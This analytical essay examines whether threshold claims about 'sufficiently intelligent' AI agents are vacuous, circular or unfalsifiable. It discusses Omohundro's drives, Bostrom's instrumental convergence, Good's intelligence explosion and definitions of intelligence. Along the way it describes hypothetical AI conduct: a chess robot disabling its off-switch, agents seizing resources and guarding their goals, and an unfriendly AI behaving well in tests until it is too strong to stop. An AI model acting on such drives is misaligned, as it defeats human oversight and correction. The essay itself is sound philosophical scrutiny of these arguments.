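# Are claims about what a "sufficiently intelligent" agent would do vacuous, circular or unfalsifiable?

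## What the claims say and what critics object to

Many predictions about artificial intelligence have the form "any sufficiently intelligent agent would do X". Researchers who worry about advanced AI have used this form to argue that such systems would gather resources, resist shutdown and guard their goals against change. Optimists have used it to argue that such systems would be moral. A statement of this form is a threshold claim, and its threshold is the level of intelligence at and above which the behaviour should appear. Critics often object that whoever makes such a claim can set the threshold wherever the behaviour happens to begin.

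The best-known early claim of this kind is in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It describes drives "that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", including drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. By a drive, Omohundro meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which says that agents with very different goals will pursue similar intermediate goals "as long as they possess a sufficient level of intelligence".

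Recent papers still use this wording. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the argument that "sufficiently capable AI agents" will seek power over humanity. In *The Veto Variable* (2026), the thesis covers "sufficiently capable goal-directed agents, whatever their terminal goal".

### Agents, goals and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is a system that acts on the world to bring something about, whatever the system is made of. In a March 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applied his argument equally to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, as long as the system picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, while an intermediate or instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve the final goal. For a student whose final goal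 is to become a doctor, passing chemistry is an intermediate goal.

Most versions of the argument also assume that the agent compares its options by expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a value, called the outcome's utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of these values, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

Omohundro's favourite example is a robot that cares only about chess. Suppose each game it plays has a value of 1. If left running, it will play 1,000 games, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its owner switches it off before the first. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000, or 900. If it can disable the switch in the time it takes to play five games, its expected utility from doing so is 995, so a robot that maximises expected utility disables the switch. It does this only because it can't play chess when it is off, not because anyone gave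 it a wish to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) retold the argument as just this point.

The sum applies, though, only if the robot knows that it has a switch, counts disabling the switch among its options, and foresees the result. An ordinary chess program meets none of these conditions. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a reference page by proponents of these arguments, lists roughly the same abilities as necessary before a machine would resist an off-switch. The machine would need to grasp its own situation in the wider world and reason backwards from goals to actions across many fields. "Sufficiently advanced" is shorthand for whatever abilities of this sort the argument at hand requires. The page calls "advanced" a "metasyntactic placeholder", meaning a word that stands in for something more definite.

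Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its current goals if it survives and keeps those goals, so it has a reason to protect both. Matter and energy are also useful for almost any goal. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making them, in order to recheck the count repeatedly, provided that this didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. Bostrom allows exceptions: an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others can trust its promises, and an agent without efficient technology may find extra resources not worth the effort of acquiring them.

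In this thesis, Bostrom observes that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes these claims: the first is about what would serve a goal, while the second is about what agents will actually do and needs its own argument. Bostrom's reason for the inference is that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would serve its goals and to act accordingly.

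Taken alone, that last remark is a tendency claim, the weaker claim that a behaviour becomes more likely as intelligence rises, with no mention of a level at which it can be counted on. The same paper's abstract refers to "a sufficient level of intelligence", which posits such a level without specifying it. Critics object to claims of this second kind.

### The complaint

An agent that plainly has goals but does not do X looks like a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent does X. The claimant answers that this agent was not intelligent enough. This answer restates the claim rather than amending it after the fact, because "every sufficiently intelligent agent does X" is logically equivalent to "every agent that does not do X is insufficiently intelligent." The claimant can give the same answer about a more intelligent agent that doesn't do X, and can keep giving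 it as long as nobody has said how much intelligence is enough. Meanwhile, the claimant counts any agent that does X as confirmation.

The objection is that someone who accepts the claim and someone who rejects it can look at the same agents, expect the same behavior from them, and never find out who is right. A critic can make this objection without thinking the claim is false, since every agent so far may really have been not intelligent enough.

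In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro used a human example, the self-improvement industry, then worth $8 billion a year, to illustrate how strong the drive to self-improvement is. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) replied in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that if people who want to improve themselves count as evidence for the thesis, people who don't should count against it. Many people make no effort to become more rational, some deliberately avoid it, and many leave high-powered careers.

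Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that keeping the strong version of the thesis requires assuming either that superintelligent AIs would have different motives from much of the human race, or that "generic humans raised to superintelligence would develop AI drives". The second assumption applies the "not intelligent enough" answer to every living human. They thought this assumption might well be true, but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

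### Vacuous, circular, unfalsifiable

Critics call such claims vacuous, circular or unfalsifiable. These are different faults, though critics often use the words interchangeably. A more everyday threshold claim, "a sufficiently strong person can lift this stone", helps to tell them apart.

A claim is vacuous when every possible behaviour is consistent with it. Suppose the speaker counts a lift of zero centimetres as lifting the stone. Then the claim holds even if nobody who tries can move the stone. It is vacuous because "lift" now covers every possible outcome, however precisely the speaker defines strength.

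Critics have called the claim that advanced agents would maximise expected utility vacuous. Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks exactly that course of behaviour above all others. Even a robot that twitches on the floor is maximising utility if its utility function favours twitching. Armstrong and colleagues likewise write that, in the abstract, calling an agent an expected utility maximiser "is not informative".

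A claim is circular when it relies on a definition or premise that already contains the conclusion. For example, someone might argue that anyone who can deadlift 200 kilograms can lift the stone, because it is the kind of stone that people who can deadlift 200 kilograms can lift. The reason only restates the claim, so it gives no support. The claim may still be true, and it is definite enough to test by asking people who can deadlift that much to try lifting the stone.

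*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht, argues that a repaired version of the chess argument is circular. The post maintains that a chess program searches a space of moves that its designers laid down. Its goal has no meaning outside that space, so extra computing power will never lead it to steal hardware or attack grandmasters. A defender might reply by imagining a program whose options do extend beyond the game. The post calls this "begging the question", or circular reasoning, because the defender adds the dangerous options and then presents them as a discovery. If you teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people, it should be no surprise when it kills its opponent.

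A claim is unfalsifiable when no observation anyone could make would count against it. This time the speaker means ordinary lifting and measures strength on a barbell, but claims only that anyone who can lift more than some unspecified number of kilograms could lift the stone. The claim is not vacuous, because it would be false if the stone were too smooth for anyone to grip. It is not circular either, because the barbell measures strength independently of the stone. But each failed attempt shows only that the number is higher than that person's best. If such attempts are the only evidence available, the claim is unfalsifiable.

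Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They call the argument "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact". The philosopher Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, had earlier identified a mechanism that can produce the same result. Bostrom warns that an unfriendly AI "of sufficient intelligence" may behave well under testing and show its real aims only once it is too strong to stop. Danaher doubts whether, on this view, any amount of good behaviour in tests could establish that a system was safe. If weaker systems are also said to behave well because they are not intelligent enough to misbehave, then good behaviour has an explanation at every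 level of intelligence.

The three faults are not completely independent. A vacuous claim is trivially unfalsifiable, because no observation can contradict a claim that excludes nothing. But an unfalsifiable claim need not be vacuous, as the barbell case shows. The stone claim has all three faults if "sufficiently strong" just means "strong enough to lift this stone". The definition then contains the conclusion, the sentence is true whatever happens, and no trial could count against it. This is probably why people confuse the three terms.

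A defender has to answer each objection differently. To answer the charge of vacuity, the defender needs to describe a behaviour that the claim forbids. Answering circularity takes a reason that does not already assume the conclusion, and answering unfalsifiability takes an observation that would count against the claim and that somebody could actually make. If the argument depends on how intelligent an agent is, it also helps to have a way of measuring intelligence that does not rely on the behaviour being predicted. Strength can be measured independently with a barbell, but there is no such measure of intelligence that everyone accepts, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects the idea that intelligence lies along a single line at all.

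### The same form with a happy ending

The threshold claims so far have been alarming, but optimists can make them too. In a footnote, Danaher expresses some sympathy for a tendency claim, that if there are objective and verifiable moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them. The philosopher Leonard Dung takes on the stronger claim that a superintelligence, an AI vastly superior to humans in intellect, must have good goals.

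In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reconstructs and rejects an argument that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The argument has three premises: objective moral truths exist; they are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them; and anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.

Dung considers a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. The last premise allows for such a machine, but implies that its announcement was not a genuine moral judgement, since a genuine one would have motivated it. "This is not comforting", Dung remarks. The example is consistent with the link between judgement and motive, but the machine still kills everyone.

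An optimist could also say that such a machine was never truly intelligent. A defender of Omohundro says the same about people who don't care to improve themselves, so if this reply is a fault in one argument, it is a fault in both.

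## The missing threshold: four readings of "sufficiently"

A defender who replies that some machine was not intelligent enough leaves open what its intelligence had to be enough for. In ordinary speech, a phrase after "enough" usually specifies this. "Mary is old enough to drive" compares Mary's age with the lowest age at which the law lets someone drive. *The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So... That* (Meier 2003) gives roughly this account of "enough" and "too", on which both words compare two amounts on one scale. In Mary's case, the second amount depends on the phrase "to drive" and on which limit the speaker has in mind. If the limit is reaching the pedals and not the law, Mary may be old enough at twelve. Without "to drive" or a context that supplies some other purpose, there is nothing to compare Mary's age with.

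The phrase "sufficiently intelligent agent" omits what the intelligence is sufficient for. In "any sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire resources", the only purpose mentioned is acquiring resources.

Even with the purpose supplied, such phrases have two senses. Hacquard (2005), in *Aspect and Actuality Entailment*, separates them with French verb forms. "Jean était assez rapide pour s'enfuir" means only that Jean was quick enough that he could have escaped. He may still have stayed, for instance because he didn't want to escape. "Jean a été assez rapide pour s'enfuir" means that he did escape, so adding "but he didn't" would be a contradiction. English uses "was quick enough to escape" for both.

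This ambiguity matters for threshold claims. A machine may be intelligent enough to be able to disable its off-switch, but the claim is about what it would do, and the dispute is usually about whether it would want to.

Hacquard also shows how an "enough" sentence can become empty. To explain the reading on which the person actually did the thing, Meier suggests that the speaker considers only the actual course of events. If John did leave early, the lowest cleverness at which he leaves early is then the cleverness he in fact has, so "John was clever enough to leave early" means only that John was at least as clever as he was. If he stayed, there is no such lowest degree, and the sentence is neither true nor false. Hacquard rejects the analysis because people think the sentence is false when John stays. Still, the analysis describes some threshold claims rather well.

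### The readings in symbols

Write I(a) for the intelligence of an agent a, and X(a) for "a does X". The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and → means "if … then". A threshold claim can then mean any of these:

1. The trivial reading: every agent intelligent enough to do X does X, where doing X is the only test of being intelligent enough. In symbols, ∀a (X(a) → X(a)).
2. The some-level reading: there is some level T such that every agent at or above T does X. In symbols, ∃T ∀a (I(a) ≥ T → X(a)).
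3. The named-level claim: every agent at or above a stated level, say 50 points on a particular test, does X. In symbols, ∀a (I(a) ≥ 50 → X(a)).
4. The tendency claim: the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to do X. In symbols, if i > j, then P(X | I = i) > P(X | I = j), where P(X | I = i) is the chance that an agent of intelligence i does X.

The trivial reading needs no scale of intelligence, while the others do. A named-level claim implies the some-level reading, because naming a level implies that there is one, but the reverse does not hold. Among named-level claims, those with a lower threshold are stronger. If every agent at level 50 or above does X, then so does every agent at level 60 or above, but not the other way round.

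The tendency claim neither implies the some-level reading nor follows from it. If the chance of X rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to only 2% at the top, there would be no level at which every agent does X. X might also be common among agents at 20, disappear by 40 and become universal from 90. A threshold would then exist even though the chance of X falls over part of the scale. Showing that X is certain at some level therefore requires a further argument beyond Bostrom's tendency claim.

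### What observation can settle

The philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific statement, noticed that observation can refute a claim about all things of a kind but can't prove it, and that the reverse is true of a claim that something exists. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. A single unicorn would prove "unicorns exist", but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, failing to find one in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

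The some-level reading combines the two difficulties. Proving it by observation would require finding a level and then inspecting every agent above it, including agents nobody has built yet. Refuting it would require eliminating every candidate for T, but any finite set of observations eliminates candidates only up to the score of the most intelligent agent observed. If that agent scores 60 and does not do X, T may still be 61.

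In the 1950s the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, studied what he called "all-and-some" statements, which mix "all" with "some". His examples include "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" and "Every substance is soluble in some solvent". Nobody can refute the statement about solvents, because a lump that has survived every liquid in the laboratory may still dissolve in a new one, and nobody can prove it, because there is always another substance to try.

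The some-level reading puts the quantifiers in the opposite order, "there is a level such that every agent …". Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, calls this form "some-and-all" and remarks that philosophers rarely discuss it. Watkins discusses it in a footnote about denials. To deny that every substance has a solvent is to hold that there is a substance which nothing dissolves. Observation can neither prove nor refute the original claim, so it can neither prove nor refute the denial. The same holds for thresholds. To deny the some-level reading is to hold that for every level, however high, some agent at or above it does not do X, and no finite set of observations could establish that.

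Watkins insisted that such statements are not vacuous. No list of failed experiments can refute "Every substance has a solvent", but the statement contradicts the hypothesis that gold is insoluble. Likewise, the claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents acquire resources contradicts the hypothesis that an agent whose only goal is to shut itself down at once will never acquire any, however intelligent it is. So people can argue about the some-level reading on theoretical grounds even when they can't test it.

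However, a statement's form does not determine whether it is testable. Mongin takes a counterexample from the economist Herbert Simon, the statement that there is a constant k such that y = kx in every observation. Here too "there is" comes before "every", yet two measurements can refute the statement. If y is 2 when x is 1, k must be 2, but if y is then 6 when x is 2, k must be 3.

The difference is how much an observation reveals about the unknown number. In Simon's example, one measurement fixes k exactly. If an agent at 50 does not do X, we learn only that T is above 50. If an agent at 50 does X, we learn nothing about T, because the some-level reading allows agents below T to do X too. Observations can raise the lower bound on T but never set an upper bound, so they never conflict.

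There are two ways to change this. Watkins's remedy for statements of existence is to limit the search. If there is a mermaid in a region that you can explore completely, you will find her. If you can explore only a random tenth of the region, your chance is one in ten, and if the region has no boundary, you have no reason to expect to find her. A claimant can limit the search for T by setting a ceiling. "There is a threshold, and it is no higher than 80" is logically equivalent to "every agent at or above 80 does X", which is a named-level claim. So the claimant does not have to know where the threshold lies, and the ceiling may be far above it.

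The other way is to make the level necessary as well as sufficient, so that agents at or above T do X and agents below T do not. On Hacquard's account of "Jean a été assez rapide", the speaker takes for granted some degree of quickness, perhaps unknown, such that Jean escaped if and only if he was at least that quick. A claim of this form about all agents is testable even if it doesn't specify a value for T. An agent at 40 that does X and an agent at 50 that doesn't would together refute it, because T would have to be both at most 40 and above 50.

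### Levels that no agent reaches, and levels that vary with the goal

The some-level reading can be true merely because no agent reaches the threshold T, just as logicians count "every unicorn in the room is asleep" as true if the room contains no unicorns. Suppose that physics limits how intelligent anything can be, and that the scale continues beyond the limit. If T lies above the limit, no possible agent reaches it, and "every agent at or above T does X" is true for any X. "Every sufficiently intelligent agent hoards resources" is then true, and so is "every sufficiently intelligent agent gives all its resources away". On these assumptions, the some-level reading is vacuous because it doesn't rule out any behaviour by any agent that could exist.

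The obvious repair is to add that at least one possible agent reaches T. Then it can't be true both that every agent reaching one threshold would hoard and that every agent reaching another would give everything away. But if there is a highest level that any agent could reach, T may be that level. In that case, the repaired claim means only that the most intelligent possible agents would do X, which implies nothing about a machine somewhat more intelligent than its programmers. A threshold claim supports caution about machines that people might soon build only if those machines could reach T.

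A similar gap opens up over goals. Compare "for every goal there is a level above which agents with that goal do X" with "there is one level above which agents with any goal do X". Writing G(a) for the goal of agent a, the two claims are:

∀g ∃T ∀a ((G(a) = g and I(a) ≥ T) → X(a))

∃T ∀g ∀a ((G(a) = g and I(a) ≥ T) → X(a))

The two claims differ only in the order of their first two quantifiers, but the one that allows a separate level for each goal is weaker. Suppose the possible goals are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an agent with goal n starts to acquire resources only at level 10n. Then every goal has a level, but no single level works for all goals. An agent at level 1,000 with goal 101, for example, still acquires nothing. If the list of goals were finite, the highest of their levels would work for all of them, but the list of possible goals has no obvious end.

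Suppose an argument shows, for each goal taken separately, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would want resources. This establishes at most a separate threshold of intelligence for each goal, which is little help in predicting what a system will do when nobody knows its goal. Instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to agents with very different goals, so its threshold version needs a single threshold for all goals, or at least an upper limit on the separate ones. Such a limit may exist, since realizing that more materials allow more production is no harder for an agent that wants stamps than for one that wants paperclips. But this is a further premise about how hard it is to see the use of resources, and the word "sufficiently" makes it easy to leave out.

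### Six systems

Suppose six systems score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a test of intelligence that does not measure X. Observers see X only in the system that scores 40.

On the trivial reading, the system at 40 was intelligent enough and the other five were not, including the two that scored higher. This sounds absurd, but it isn't contradictory, because the trivial reading doesn't depend on the score.

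The results don't refute the some-level reading either, but T must now be above 60. The appearance of X at 40 doesn't support this reading, though a defender might be tempted to cite it. If the claimant had said the level was necessary as well as sufficient, the results at 40 and 50 together would have refuted the claim.

Among named-level claims, the claim that X is universal from 40 upwards is false, with two counterexamples, and the claim that it is universal from 60 upwards is false, with one. The claim that it is universal from 70 upwards has not yet been tested, and someone who moves to 70 only after seeing these results has made a different claim from the original.

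The six results provide almost no evidence for or against the tendency claim. If each system's chance of doing X equals its score as a percentage, from 10% for the lowest to 60% for the highest, the probability of getting exactly these results is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 4.0%. A rival who thinks that intelligence makes no difference might give every system the average of those chances, 35%, which makes the probability 0.65⁵ × 0.35, or about 4.1%.

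Repeated trials would change that. If the system at 50 did not do X in any of a hundred independent runs, we could reject the claim that its chance in each run was 50%. The looser claim that X becomes more common over the scale as a whole might still be true, because six systems may be a poor sample.

X may also occur only in a middle band of intelligence. Perhaps the system at 40 takes extra computing time because it has seen the benefit but not the penalty, while the systems at 50 and 60 have seen both. The ordinary use of words like "enough" makes this possibility easy to miss. Erlewine (2024) gives the example of Fred, who can drive from the age of 18 until he is 70. Linguists usually treat "old enough to drive" as true of Fred at every age from 18 upwards, even once he is "too old to drive". English speakers rarely have reason to call an agent too intelligent to do something, but if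 X does stop at some higher level and never returns, the some-level reading is false, although six systems could not show that it is.

### A threshold that mathematicians left unnamed

A claim with an unnamed threshold can be respectable. In 1937 I. M. Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some constant C is the sum of three primes, as 21 is the sum of 3, 7 and 11. According to Helfgott (2014), in *The ternary Goldbach problem*, the proof gave no way to find C, so nobody could name a number that the theorem was known to cover. Later mathematicians found explicit values for C, but the best one before 2013 was 2 × 10¹³⁴⁶, and a computer the size of the universe could not have checked all the smaller cases. Fine-tuning the old methods would not have brought C within reach of a computer check. Helfgott (2013), in *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true*, used substantially better methods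 to bring C down to 10²⁷. Helfgott and Platt (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875 · 10^30*, had already checked the odd numbers well past that point by computer. Together the two results show that every odd number from 7 up is the sum of three primes.

Threshold claims about intelligence lack the kind of scale used in Vinogradov's theorem on sufficiently large odd numbers. Everyone agrees which of two odd numbers is larger, and there are always more of them above any threshold, so the theorem can't be true merely because no number qualifies. There is no such agreement about which of two agents is more intelligent.

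The other is a proof. Proofs of this kind estimate the number of ways to write n as a sum of three primes, using a main term plus an error. In Helfgott's simplified illustration, the main term is n² and the error is at most 100n^(3/2). The main term is larger once n passes 10,000, so beyond that point there must be at least one way. Because the main term grows faster, it must eventually exceed the error, even if nobody has worked out where. Omohundro's calculation about the chess robot also compares two quantities, but neither depends on how intelligent the robot is, so the calculation cannot show that there is a level of intelligence from which every such robot disables its switch.

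### Vague thresholds and absent ones

Defenders could fairly reply that few useful thresholds are exact. We can believe that sufficiently hot water scalds without knowing the exact temperature at which it starts to. It is unclear whether some temperatures are hot enough, but 20 °C clearly isn't and 95 °C clearly is, so a person who held a hand in water at 95 °C for a minute without injury would have refuted the claim.

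Vagueness of this kind doesn't harm claims about intelligence either. Suppose someone puts the threshold "somewhere between 40 and 60" and refuses to be more precise. Systems that score 45 or 55 can't test the claim, but a system that scores 60 or above and doesn't do X is a counterexample. The upper limit could also be a description of abilities instead of a number, as long as people can tell whether a system has them without first checking whether it does X.

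A threshold is absent when nothing would clearly count as above it. In conversation, this is easy to confuse with a vague threshold, because a claimant can say "it's only a rough notion" in either case. A critic can check by asking the claimant to describe, without mentioning X, one real or imagined system that would definitely be intelligent enough. A claimant with a vague threshold in mind can answer, if only by choosing a system far above the doubtful range.

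## Circularity: defining intelligence by what it achieves

A claim about a sufficiently intelligent system can be circular even if the description of the system never mentions the conclusion. For example, someone might claim that such a system would get past any safeguard people build, and describe the system as one that overcomes every obstacle it meets. A safeguard is an obstacle, so the description already contains the conclusion. This mistake is easy to make and hard to spot because researchers often define intelligence by success in reaching goals.

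### Definitions in terms of success

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter produced the best-known formal definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's intelligence is then

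Υ(π) = Σ_(μ∈E) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more.
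- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in E, and Υ is the total.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10. An agent that earns the full reward of 1 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one gets 2^(−3), or 0.125, from the pair. An agent that does the reverse gets about 0.001. This is why the chess computer Deep Blue has a very low Υ, even though it excels at one complicated game.

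Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore offers a workable estimate. In theory, AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. AIXI considers every environment that fits its history so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the equations for AIXI, so AIXI comes top "per definition", as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) puts it.

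An agent's score under the formula also depends on whether it pursues reward. An agent that understands everything but doesn't care about reward will collect little and score low. Legg and Hutter accept that such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they set the case aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that "highly intelligent agents pursue rewards effectively" is true by definition on their measure, so it isn't evidence that intelligence makes a machine ambitious.

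In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence by comparison with people rather than by total reward, as a mind that thinks far better than they do in "virtually all domains of interest". If military strategy and persuasion are among those domains, a superintelligence is by definition far better than us at both. The claims that anyone could build one, and that it would want to use those abilities against us, still need arguments.

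Another family of definitions starts from "optimization power", the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in the agent's preferences. One way to measure it is by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's standards, as the one it brings about. The smaller the share, the greater the power, so a share of one in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, equates intelligence with exercising optimization power efficiently and across many fields. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon use the same notion in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012).

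Yudkowsky puts little weight on how intelligence is defined. He argues that early scientists who wondered why fire is hot did better to point at the orange stuff coming off the sticks than to define fire as a release of phlogiston, because that definition would have assumed an answer. He would likewise identify intelligence by pointing to whatever comes out of brains and lets people play chess, price bonds and invent guns. "Choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality," he writes. He is responding to critics who define self-improvement so narrowly that no machine could manage it, but the remark applies equally to people who define a machine so generously that it can't fail.

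### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The most influential argument from a definition of this sort is older than all of these. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, argued in a single paragraph that one very clever machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human.
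2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at designing machines.
4. So it could design even better machines.
5. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, just as "she speaks Estonian" follows from "she speaks every European language", so we don't need an experiment to check it.

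Step 4 also leans on the definition, more than it seems to. Suppose people design the first ultraintelligent machine without help. If it can design better machines than any human can, it can design a machine better than itself, since it is itself a machine that humans designed. But now suppose that this machine is already as good as physics allows. Then nothing can improve on its designers' work, and it doesn't count as ultraintelligent in Good's sense, however brilliant it is. The definition applies only where there is room for improvement. Whether any machine could ever meet it is therefore a question about the world, and Good's argument has to borrow the answer from elsewhere. (If "surpass" means only that the machine designs faster or more cheaply, step 4 doesn't follow at all.)

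The definition does not establish step 5, because it compares machines with humans, not one machine with the next. The second machine might be only slightly better than the first, or better at everything except designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers later split the argument into steps that make these gaps easier to see. His version, as given on the reference page *Intelligence explosion*, is that there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Someone can accept that AI will lead to AI+ but reject the further step to AI++.

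Yudkowsky treats this as a question of returns on investment. He uses the symbol k, borrowed from nuclear physics, for the number of further units of improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose the first gain is 10 points. If k is 0.5, the later gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If k is exactly 1, every gain is 10 points. If k is 1.1, the gains grow, and the twentieth after the first is about 67 points. Only the last case fits Good's word "explosion", but all three are consistent with his definition.

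A nuclear pile becomes self-sustaining when k, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron, reaches one. Before the first controlled chain reaction in 1942, Enrico Fermi calculated that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, and it did. He had located the threshold in advance on a scale, the number of layers, that is defined without reference to the reaction. Yudkowsky tells the story to argue that nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood neutrons.

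The indirect evidence about k is mixed. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, stresses that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for the other side. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more evolution. He also notes that people have never been able to spend the proceeds of their inventions on bigger or faster brains.

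Neither body of evidence settles the matter. Thorstad's figures measure what a fixed amount of research yields, but machines that design machines would also increase the amount and quality of research. Chips kept improving for decades despite the eighteenfold fall because the industry added labour and capital. Thorstad doubts that anyone can keep up such increases, though he grants that machine researchers may have advantages that people lack. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Good said that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but only the third step of his argument is beyond question.

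### Does the word explain anything?

In a June 2011 blog post called *The Betterness Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a man who discovers a general theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve himself and the theory, and is soon improving everything around him. Hanson finds this silly, since better health, better organisation and better cars have too little in common for one theory to be much use. He thinks a general theory of intelligence has much the same problem, because "intelligent" means something close to "mentally better". One commenter replied that a better cup of tea and a better car share no underlying mechanism, whereas intelligent behaviour may well have mechanisms that somebody could improve. That reply is correct but doesn't settle the question, because Hanson's complaint then depends on whether such common mechanisms exist.

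Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote as XiXiDu, went further in *The Futility of Intelligence*. The post is closely adapted from an essay in which Yudkowsky attacked "emergence" as an empty explanation, and it applies Yudkowsky's tests to "intelligence". One test is to delete the word. For example, someone might claim that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. Kruel thinks this claim loses nothing if it is shortened to "an AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology". Another test is to replace the word with "magic". Kruel doesn't object to saying that a machine follows a particular algorithm, as long as the speaker specifies which one.

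Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, replied that "The cheetah will win the race, because it is very fast" explains something, since it rules out other ways of winning, such as a head start or rivals who weren't trying. Similarly, if General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, he didn't win them through greater numbers, better weapons or luck. We could go on to explain speed by muscles and intelligence by neurons, but an explanation doesn't have to start at that level.

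Alexander's examples show what is wrong with the deletion test. "The cheetah will win" and "the cheetah will win because it is fast" predict the same winner for this race, but the reason affects what we should expect in the next race, when the cheetah has no head start. Deleting "by using its superhuman intelligence" loses the same kind of information, if we have some idea what else the intelligence would let the machine do.

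Another commenter raised the problem of luck. Anyone can count soldiers or compare rifles, but the commenter saw no way to measure tactical ability except by making generals fight repeatedly and seeing who wins. If a general wins four even battles in a row, one in sixteen generals of ordinary skill would have the same record. Alexander replied that someone who began with even odds between skill and luck should now be about 93% sure of skill. The commenter questioned the even odds, since very few generals, or none, may have such ability. If one general in a hundred has it, and such generals always win, then four straight wins raise the probability of skill only from 1% to about 14%.

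Alexander also suggested looking beyond the battles, by asking whether other generals thought Lee's tactics were brilliant, whether Lee was good at chess and war games, and what his grades were at West Point. The answers would support Alexander's case better than the probability does, because someone could find most of them without knowing who won any of the battles.

Kruel later argued in *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'* that the concept is too vague for estimating how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how large the advantage would be. The cheetah example doesn't answer this objection, because we can measure a cheetah's speed in metres per second and work out how much of a head start an antelope needs. "Very intelligent" explains an outcome in the same way as "very fast" does, but we have no comparable units for intelligence.

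### The fittest and the luckiest

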